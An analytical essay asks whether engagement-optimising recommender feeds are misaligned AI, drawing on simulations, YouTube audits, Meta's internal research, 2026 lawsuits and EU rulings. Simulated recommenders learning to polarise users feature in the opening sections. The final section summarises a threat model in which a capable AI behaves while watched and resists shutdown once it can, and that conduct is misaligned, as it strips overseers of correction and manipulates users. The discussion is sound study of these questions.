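Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a system on five simulated readers, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

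The system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the reader was on. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing readers mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing readers got the reverse. The centrist, whom the system had no way to polarise, got centrist articles. The system also used this strategy on readers who were not part of its training.

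Nobody programmed the system to polarise people, but the researchers designed the simulated readers so that polarising them raised its score. They also tested a crude alternative, which picked ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it got a similar score. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though others worked about as well. But around a third of the alternative's random articles would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised readers a little by accident. We therefore can't tell from its score how well a system could do without polarising anyone.

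One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks users would have made with their original tastes. But then someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

### Putting a price on changed tastes

Carroll and colleagues try to allow for ordinary changes in taste. In their simulation, users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and people with particular tastes choose less randomly, which makes them more profitable to serve. The researchers judge users' choices against three sets of tastes: those the users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if a system had picked items at random.

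| Value of what users chose, judged by | Short-sighted system | Far-sighted system | Far-sighted system trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted system earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but it left users with things that had no value by their original tastes. Training the system on all three scores solved this problem and cut its engagement by 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, though a company might consider it large. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted system. The high total of 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained this system to maximise that total.

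An operator might be able to forecast how a new system would change users' tastes before launching it. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. It estimated their tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules governing the users' behaviour. Using it on real people would require assuming how tastes lead to choices, and nobody could check the results against people's true tastes.

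When CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced this work, it said that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs and mood. Those systems existed only in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They also say nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

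Deciding which changes to penalise is also difficult, because some are welcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible standards for systems that can change what people want. Each one either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The same problem affects chatbots trained on user approval.

### Would changing people pay?

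In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked for real-world evidence. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that today's systems do, arguing that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

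Invented numbers can help test this objection. Suppose that showing a post gets 0.2 fewer clicks today, on average, than showing the best alternative, but raises the chance of a click on every later visit by 0.001. If the system weights each visit at 99% of the one before, the later gains add up to 0.099 of a click, which is less than the 0.2 lost today. The effect on each later visit would have to be about twice as large to make up the loss.

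The size of a platform doesn't change this calculation, because showing a worse post to more people multiplies the loss as well as the gain. A large platform can, however, find very small effects. With about a million users in each group, an experiment could detect a change of 0.002 in the chance of a click.

The objection is weaker when the competing posts are about equally attractive. If showing the taste-changing post loses only 0.01 of a click today, the same later gains are nearly ten times the loss. A feed chooses among thousands of posts, and many must be almost tied. Small effects on people's tastes could therefore decide many rankings, if the system can detect them.

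Another participant, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds. People click on it, so a system designed to get clicks shows it, and they may become more extreme as a result, as in the two-visit example with the tempting video. SamClarke replied that it doesn't matter whether a model "intends" to radicalise anyone. In response, reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether the model's effect on users' preferences helps to explain why it did best in training. reallyeli guessed that training would still pick a model that shows extreme posts even if they had no effect on how predictable people are.

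Nobody in the thread produced data that could distinguish between the explanations. Ozzie Gooen argued that partisan news channels change what their viewers want, so a system that sends people to those channels must too. This reasonably suggests that feeds influence people, but it applies just as well to a system that picks posts only to get the next click. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed several articles that argue for worrying about recommenders and found them unconvincing. He added that people who have studied the subject deeply tend to see different problems from the ones most people imagine.

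### Which platforms optimise for the long run?

At least one large platform meets the technical condition. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* describes a production system at YouTube that uses reinforcement learning. The system learns from logs of clicks and viewing time, and corrects for the influence of its earlier versions on what people saw.

YouTube later used a far-sighted method for ranking as well. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe a system that takes predictions of users' short-term behaviour and arranges videos to maximise long-term user satisfaction. Satisfaction is a better goal than clicks, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change what users want, because a system can also raise satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy. "Long-term" can also mean different lengths of time, and a system that looks ahead only to the end of an evening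 has little to gain from a change in taste that takes months.

Meta has applied reinforcement learning to advertising. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that favours recommendations leading to more engagement later. A participant in a forum thread pointed out that Facebook has also experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications.

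X's published ranking formula, by contrast, adds up predictions of a user's immediate responses to a post. Any incentive to change what users want would have to come from how the company tests and selects its models.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

YouTube uses far-sighted methods, so it is a good place to look for the effects Russell describes. Researchers have mostly looked for "rabbit holes", chains of recommendations that lead from ordinary videos to extreme ones.

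The early results seem to conflict. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev found that, among 800 political channels, YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones over radical ones. Another audit in the survey had the same result, and also found that chains of recommendations moved from sad videos towards happier ones. A third found that YouTube creates filter bubbles, mostly showing people more of what they already watch, particularly if they lean right.

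These findings are compatible if YouTube rarely leads people to extreme videos but keeps recommending them to people who already watch them. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) found a similar pattern. Overall, YouTube was no longer more likely to recommend a conspiracy video than the viewer's previous video would suggest. But after someone clicked on one, the chance that YouTube would recommend another was high, though it had fallen over the previous year. Because of that fall, a reassuring audit of today's YouTube is weak evidence about YouTube in earlier years.

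A filter bubble might reflect what viewers choose rather than what the system recommends. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) separates the two using bots (automated accounts). Several bots first watch the same sequence of videos as a real person, so YouTube has the same information about all of them. Some then follow YouTube's recommendations, and the researchers compare what they watch with what the real person went on to watch. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, especially when they had copied someone who watched a lot of partisan content. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, is quoted as saying that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than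 they usually do.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations are less partisan than the choices of its partisan viewers. It is weaker evidence about whether recommendations change tastes, because bots have no tastes to change. Recommendations may also have partly shaped the real viewers' tastes before the study began, in which case the comparison attributes an earlier effect of the system to the viewers.

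Only experiments on people can test whether recommendations change the viewer. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. They altered the recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes. This substantially changed what people watched, but they detected no polarising effect of more partisan recommendations on people's attitudes.

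The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that one evening on YouTube radicalises people, but only weak evidence against slow change over months. They also measured political attitudes, whereas Russell's mechanism requires only a change in what people will click on. Someone might come to like angry political videos without changing their mind about any policy.

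An average effect near zero can also hide a few serious cases. Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports researchers' warning that even slight amplification could do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's. If the site radicalised one in 10,000 of its about 247 million regular American users (an invented rate), that would be nearly 25,000 people, and none of these studies would detect it.

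Overall, the research gives little support to Russell's claim that feeds push users in general towards political extremes, but it doesn't refute his account of the mechanism. If people with mainstream tastes are the easiest to serve because there are more videos for them, a system that shaped its users for profit would make their tastes more mainstream. Auditors who looked only for radicalisation would see that change as a good result.

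### Testing whether selection favoured influence

The claim that feeds influence people has the best support. The evidence includes the shift in opinions on X and the change in warmth towards the other party when researchers re-ranked hostile posts. The claim that this influence raises engagement has some support. People whom researchers paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments stopped, so whatever gets people to use an app more today probably also makes them use it more next month. But that is a change in habit, which may have nothing to do with the topics or opinions people like. So far, only simulations support the claim that training or testing picked a real system because it changes people.

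An operator could test that strongest claim directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition and reallyeli's question both depend on what the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change anyone. The operator could approximate this with a model of its users like the one Carroll and colleagues built. It would train the recommender twice, once on simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see and once on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed, and compare the two feeds. The comparison would be accurate only to the extent that the model matches real users.

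Researchers could use A/B tests to study this in real people. zdgroff proposed giving a recommender to only one of two groups, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. reallyeli objected that this would not show why the system behaves as it does. But comparing the lasting change in users with the margin by which a new version won its A/B test could show why the company kept that version.

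Suppose a new version of a feed wins a three-month test by 0.3% in engagement. The company then returns everyone to the old version and resets their follows and viewing histories to their pre-test state. If the group that had the new version still engages 0.4% more, the new version must have changed the users, because nothing else differs between the groups. Without that change, it would have lost by about 0.1%. If it had won by 1%, it would have won without changing them, and its effect on them would have been a by-product.

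A single result like this could be luck, and a lasting rise in engagement might reflect habit rather than taste. The company could check for a change in taste by showing both groups the same posts and comparing which ones they click on. If version after version won only because of lasting changes in users, that would be strong evidence for Russell's mechanism. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't choose which versions a company launches. Companies that already keep some users on older versions for months could add it at modest cost.

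## Is the gap a technical failure or a company's choice?

The public will probably never see most of the tests that companies run on their own feeds, but engineers have published some, employees have leaked others, and lawsuits have revealed more. Several times, a company learned that its ranking was doing something users disliked. How the company responded and what it gave up by doing so help to show what it wanted.

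### Clickbait, and what replaced it

In its early years, YouTube recommended the videos that people were most likely to click on. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewers clicked, felt cheated and left. In 2012 the company began ranking by expected viewing time instead. It kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%, a figure that Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, gave on the company's blog in 2021.

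Facebook had a similar problem with news headlines. In a survey it announced in 2014, 80% of the time users preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Its engineers began to count it against an article when users quickly returned to Facebook after clicking, and two years later they added a classifier for phrases common in clickbait headlines.

These are the clearest cases of a misspecified objective. Staff at both companies saw that clicks were a poor measure of interest, and YouTube accepted a large drop in the old metric to replace it. But both companies had little reason to defend clickbait, because somebody who leaves after ten seconds sees few advertisements and may not return. So these cases are weak evidence about what either company would do if a fix permanently cost it money.

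Viewing time was also a flawed measure, since people can watch for two hours and regret it. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't answer. Goodrow presents this as a sign that the company aims at satisfaction. That may be true, but he doesn't say how much predicted ratings count relative to predicted viewing time, and a company could collect ratings for years without letting them have much effect on its recommendations.

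### Less use now, more use later

*Notifications: why less is more*, a 2022 post by Meta's analysts, reports an experiment in which some Facebook users got only the few notifications they were most likely to value. These users visited less at first but were more satisfied. The drop in visits then shrank, and after about a year they were visiting more than people who got the usual number of notifications.

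A company could miss this, even if nobody there wants to annoy users, because it judges its teams over too short a period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change lowers visits by 2% for six months and raises them by 1% from then on. A team with a one-year target would record a net loss and probably cancel the change, although the company would break even after eighteen months and gain for as long as the effect lasted after that.

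By Meta's own standard, the old notifications were a mistake. But the analysts counted the experiment as a success partly because visits rose. A case in which users became more satisfied and the company kept the change even though visits stayed down would be better evidence of its priorities. Companies publish far fewer cases like that.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's best-known ranking change is harder to classify. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Later that month he told investors that an earlier change, which showed people fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of the site's roughly 1.4 billion daily users.

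The *Wall Street Journal* described the new formula in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty. The software adjusted these points according to how close the poster and the person responding were. It also credited posts for "downstream" interactions, the comments and reshares that a user's reshare would probably prompt from other people.

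Comments and reshares turned out to be a poor measure of meaningful contact. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

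The data scientists proposed removing the extra credit for downstream interactions. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. When staff suggested extending the change to other subjects in 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if doing so would materially reduce the number of meaningful social interactions, according to an internal note about the meeting.

His reported answer makes little sense if the metric was only a proxy for healthy contact between people. In that case, a drop in the metric is a poor reason to reject a fix that was proposed because the metric counts the wrong things. The answer makes more sense if Facebook wanted the comments and reshares themselves. The *Journal* reported that comments and original posts had declined through 2017, which worried people inside the company because a social network needs its users to post.

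A more charitable explanation may be that Zuckerberg accepted the findings about politics and health but doubted that they applied to holiday photographs and local news. Facebook also denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice-president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track them down.

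In October 2021 the *Washington Post* reported a smaller correction. From 2017 Facebook's formula gave every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Staff warned early on that this might favour provocative posts, and by 2019 data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry face in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not change.

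Profit can't easily explain why that correction took three years, since it didn't reduce activity. A large organisation with many competing projects may be slow, or its managers may have wrongly assumed that the fix would reduce activity. The angry face case is therefore consistent with a misspecified objective that the company eventually corrected. The downstream credit also began as a misspecified objective, but for the subjects where Facebook declined the fix, it looks more like an accident that the company found useful and kept.

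### What Meta's researchers found

Haugen's documents also included research on Instagram. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such feelings. It added that for eleven of the twelve problems studied, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with them more often said Instagram helped than hurt. It also said that some of the research relied on as few as 40 people.

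These replies are partly fair. People are not very good at knowing what causes their moods, so the survey doesn't establish that Instagram harmed anyone. But it gave the company a reason to look further, and body image was the exception among the twelve problems.

A study with a stronger design, Meta's "Project Mercury", became public through litigation. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to a filing by school districts that Reuters reported in November 2025, those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The districts allege that Meta then ended the project and said internally that media coverage had influenced the participants. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company ended the study because its method was flawed.

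His objection has some merit, since people who know they have given up an app may expect to feel better. The deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues has the same weakness, and it also found that people reported feeling better after leaving Facebook. Meta cooperated with that experiment in the same year, so it was not refusing all such research. But the study's flaws are a weak reason to keep Mercury's results private, since Meta could have published them and explained its doubts.

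Trial lawyers have used other documents to show what Meta wanted. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one on how to win over teenagers: "we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, though the minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew some of its users were under the minimum age. They contain less about how its engineers set the ranking, and a company may want young users without wanting them to be unhappy.

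Lawyers also choose the most damaging pages from a very large collection, just as a press office announces only a company's good decisions. Almost any company of Meta's size would have a few striking examples of damaging documents. To judge Meta's motives, it would help to know how often staff raised concerns about harm and how often the company acted on them. Neither side in a lawsuit has much reason to compile those figures.

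### What courts and regulators decided in 2026

| Case | Outcome | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both liable on 25 March and awarded $6 million | Under appeal by Meta |
| US states against Meta, Oakland | Trial opened on 18 August, settlement on 26 August for about $17 billion | Settled without a verdict |
| European Commission on TikTok's addictive design | Breach found in February | Preliminary |
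| European Commission on Instagram and Facebook's addictive design | Breach found on 10 July | Preliminary, investigation open |
| European Commission on TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Breach found on 6 November | Preliminary, TikTok can respond |

The plaintiff in Los Angeles was 20 at the time of the verdict and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. Hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

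Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than the posts on them. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), this was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products built to exploit young people's developing brains. Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. At trial, the defence had questioned whether "social media addiction" is a scientifically valid idea. According to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*, the defence also suggested that abuse by the plaintiff's parents had caused her difficulties.

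The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

A jury in a negligence case decides whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so helped to cause an injury. It can decide both without determining what the ranking optimised or whether that matched what the executives wanted. Meta could be negligent whether or not its feed did what the company wanted, so the verdict is not a finding that these companies run misaligned AI.

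The plaintiff argued that the companies set out to hook her. If that is right, the design worked as intended, and the gap is a conflict of interest rather than misalignment with the operator. The jury's finding that the companies knew of the danger supports this reading more than its finding of negligence does, because a company can be careless about a risk it never noticed. But the case concerned one person and several features, including autoplay and notifications as well as recommendations, so the verdict doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

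The states' trial came closer to the question of what Meta wanted. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states' lawyer told the jury Meta hid what it knew about harm to mental health and put profits above safety, while Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. A whistleblower then testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to make children's safety a priority while praising the company's practices in public (Law360, *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*). Meta settled in the second week of the trial (Morgan, 2026, *Meta Deal Highlights Advisory Jury Issues, Litigation Risk*), before anyone could answer the question.

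Reports differ on the size of Meta's settlement with the states. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts it at $17 billion, covering claims by 47 states. *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) puts the maximum at $16.68 billion and counts 29 states in the case itself. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* puts it at up to $18 billion. Florida refused to sign because it thought the terms were too weak. New Mexico sued separately and won $942 million over Meta's protections for minors, as well as an order requiring age checks and time limits.

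Even a $17 billion settlement is poor evidence about Meta's motives. A company that believed itself innocent might pay that much to avoid an unpredictable jury and the publication of more documents. Meta also promised sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Because it made that promise in the middle of a trial, the changes will show what Meta does under pressure, and a company might have agreed to them whether its gap was a technical failure or a choice.

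The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them (Article 35), as Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, and the European Commission doesn't have to prove that the operator meant any harm.

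The European Commission's February finding against TikTok concerned features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission thinks can put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission based the finding partly on TikTok's internal data and documents. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The July finding against Meta covers similar features on Instagram and Facebook, including what the Commission describes as highly personalised recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but the legal basis is contestable, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations,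 and the case was still open around the start of December (DPA, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

The November finding concerns ranking most directly. The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. As the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises, the Commission also says the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices, such as pressing the "not interested" button. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users ask for.

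If the Commission is right, TikTok can't say that it had no way of knowing what these users wanted. It could still say that the evidence conflicts, since someone who presses the button once may then watch forty similar videos to the end, and may have meant to reject only the first video. But how much weight to give each signal is a design choice, and other operators choose differently. Under the weights X published in August 2026, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a user will press "not interested" cancels out about 11 seconds of expected viewing.

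Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes TikTok as saying that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. The decision might also include figures on what happens to a feed after a user presses the button, which would be more useful for this dispute.

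### The companies' side

The platforms have a better case than their critics usually allow. People voluntarily return to these services every day, and those who move to a chronological feed use them less. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their workshop with platform staff that there is strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. Some of that use probably reflects real benefit. Habit and the fear of being left out explain part of it, but nobody has shown that they explain most.

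A company also can't optimise for well-being without measuring it, and an ordinary product test would miss most effects. An executive who hears that a feed may be hurting people, and then sees a test that detected no effect, has not obviously chosen profit over users. This defence works only if the company tries to find out whether the feed does harm, so Project Mercury counts against Meta unless the study's method was as bad as Meta says.

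Many of the harms are also disputed. The field experiments found small average effects on well-being or none, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people, the kind the Los Angeles plaintiff alleged she had suffered. It is very hard, though, to tell from one person's history what would have happened to her without the apps, and a jury that hears one moving story has little basis for estimating how common such harm is.

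Companies do sometimes give up engagement, as Facebook and YouTube also have. Zuckerberg himself told investors about the lost 50 million hours. A critic can reply that he expected the change to make more money later, and this is usually impossible to disprove. But if every sacrifice is treated as a disguised investment, nothing a company does can count in its favour. A fair test is whether the company kept the change after it became clear that the money was not coming back, though outsiders can check this in very few cases from the public record.

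### Do better objectives work?

If most of the gap comes from misspecified objectives, companies should be able to find better ones that they would want to keep. Some evidence suggests they can. Cunningham and colleagues report that adding quality measures and surveys about individual posts to engagement prediction can increase retention more than engagement prediction alone. Another promising signal is engagement from a diverse set of people, such as likes from users who normally disagree with each other. Few users adjust the controls that platforms give them, but when they do, their choices agree well with quality ratings and surveys.

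*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from researchers at Meta, proposes a way to learn more from users' behaviour. It judges an item by whether it brings people back to the platform later, rather than by how long it holds them now. The method assumes that an impulse soon fades, while an item of real value keeps raising the chance of a visit for much longer. If two videos each hold a viewer for three minutes but only one makes a visit next week more likely, that one scores higher. The paper proves that a platform could separate the two influences if its users behaved as the model assumes, and tests this on simulated data. With real people, a lasting habit would be hard to distinguish from lasting value.

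Both approaches still select for return visits, so they help users only when what increases return visits also improves users' lives. A change that made people happier but led them to visit less often would fail both tests. To make such a change, a company has to value the result for its own sake and then achieve it with a recommender it trained to do the opposite.

A large field experiment shows how that can go wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign by a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. To get people to watch less in the middle of the night, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, each under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

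For about a week in the spring of 2022, the software added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It removed the bonus as soon as a user had received a clip, so nobody got more than one boosted clip. About 18% of the treated users received a clip, compared with 2% of the rest. The researchers then compared 100,000 people from each group.

| Change relative to the control group | Campaign week | Following weeks |
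|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.8% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.2% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable change |
| Viewing of live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The reminders to go to bed increased late-night use. Most treated users never received a clip, so the effect on those who received one because of the boost was much larger than the average across the treatment group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use among these recipients rose by 93% during the campaign. The platform had altered at most one of the about 400 videos it offers the average user each day.

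Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Before it, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it lacked the data to correct this mistake. The bonus made the system show them these videos, which unintentionally tested what would hold their attention. People watched the clips, their responses went into the logs, and the next version of the model showed them more videos of the kinds that celebrity fans tend to watch.

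Several results fit this account. The treated users' feeds stayed different after the bonus ended, and the kinds of videos that gained most had generally appeared alongside celebrity content in other people's feeds. Live streams, which a separate system handles, did not gain viewers, so it is less likely that the clips had simply made people like the app more. People also became more likely to watch the videos the system recommended on almost all subjects, as they would if it had learned to match videos to their tastes more accurately.

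But nobody looked inside the recommender to see what it had learned. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in the feed rose by 3.9% while the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that viewers like celebrities. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. Alternatively, the clips may have got people into the habit of watching at night, and the feed may then have filled with whatever night-time viewers like.

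The experiment didn't measure whether anyone was worse off. Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as better matched to people's tastes, and some users may have enjoyed them more. But much of the extra viewing came in the hours when the campaign was supposed to get people to go to bed, so the campaign failed by the platform's stated aim.

It is unclear whether the platform minded. It earns money from advertising, sales and commissions on virtual gifts, all of which depend on use. But it also had a commercial reason to want people to sleep, because exhausted users may eventually give up the app. Luo and colleagues suggest that managers could deliberately use campaigns like this to discover what users would watch if the system offered it, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the original campaign's purpose. A company that did this would be choosing a result that was originally an engineering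 failure.

The campaign showed people videos encouraging them to sleep but didn't change the ranking formula, which still favored videos with high predicted viewing, likes and shares at three in the morning. A platform that wanted less late-night use could lower the weight on viewing time after 1 a.m., or subtract points for it, and compare users' sleep, satisfaction and time on the platform under the old and new formulas over several months. The new formula would intentionally reduce viewing, so whether the company kept it would be good evidence of what it wanted.

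## Is this an early form of the misalignment feared in more capable AI?

The Chinese platform could have reduced late-night viewing by editing its ranking formula, and nothing in the software would have prevented it. AI safety researchers worry most about future systems that their owners want to correct but can't. Sam Altman described feeds as the first misaligned AIs at scale, which suggests that they are an early form of those systems.

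Whether recommendation systems are an early form of the misalignment feared in more capable AI depends on what "early" means. It can mean an early stage, as with an illness that progresses unless somebody treats it. It can also mean an early case, as with a plane crash that engineers can learn from if later planes could fail for the same reason. Feeds can be early misalignment in this second sense even if TikTok's feed never grows into a superintelligence, but only if feeds and advanced AI go wrong for the same reason.

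### What feeds share with the feared systems, and what they lack

Rohin Shah describes the feared case in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). Developers train a very capable system to be, for example, a good personal assistant, but it ends up pursuing a different goal. Nobody can say in advance what that goal would be, so Shah uses making paperclips as a stand-in. While the developers are in control, the system realises that they will turn it off if it misbehaves, so it does what they want. Once it can stop them from turning it off, it makes paperclips instead.

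Stuart Russell also focuses on control. In testimony reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asks how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise concentrates on systems that seek power rather than misalignment more broadly. A feed could therefore be misaligned by most of the definitions in this debate and still not be what these researchers fear.

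Feeds resemble the feared systems in some ways. They optimize a measurable stand-in for what people want, and billions of people use them. Their owners can be slow to confirm a harm, as Facebook was with angry reactions, and reluctant to correct one that increases engagement, as it was with reshares.

But feeds lack most of what makes Shah's story frightening. X's formula adds up the predicted reactions to one post at a time and doesn't plan. A feed has a detailed model of its users, but nothing in the published systems represents the engineers, what they would object to or what they might change next. Without such a model, a feed can't try to deceive its overseers or to stop them from changing it. People at Facebook, not its ranking system, decided to keep a harmful weight.

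A feed can still produce results that look like deception or resistance when the system is only doing more of what its owners rewarded. If a company launches whatever wins a two-week test, it will tend to keep versions whose harm appears in the third month, which can look like deception because the test didn't show the harm. When the Chinese platform promoted its bedtime clips, late-night viewing rose, which can look like resistance to the campaign.

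### Does the same failure grow with capability?

The argument from continuity is that people give machines objectives that omit things they care about, and that a more capable machine does more damage to whatever is omitted. In a written statement for US senators, Russell said that "competence is the problem" and compared us to a chess player losing to a stronger program. He counts feeds as a present case. *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021) reports Russell's view that a machine needn't surpass people at everything to pose a serious risk, and that with social media algorithms "it's something that's unfolding now".

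In several mathematical models of engagement, users end up worse off as the system optimizes engagement further, which partly supports the comparison with more capable AI. But a more capable system may also be better at working out what people value, so the harm need not grow. Field experiments on feeds don't settle the matter because they compared different rankings rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same one. An operator could test this by giving some users an older, less accurate model with the same ranking weights and checking whether they were better off.

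Even if damage grows with capability, the feared case also requires planning. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes what it calls the Misspecified Goal Argument, which holds that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans and that even a slight error in their goals will turn them against us. Planning matters because a system that plans can take its owner's next move into account.

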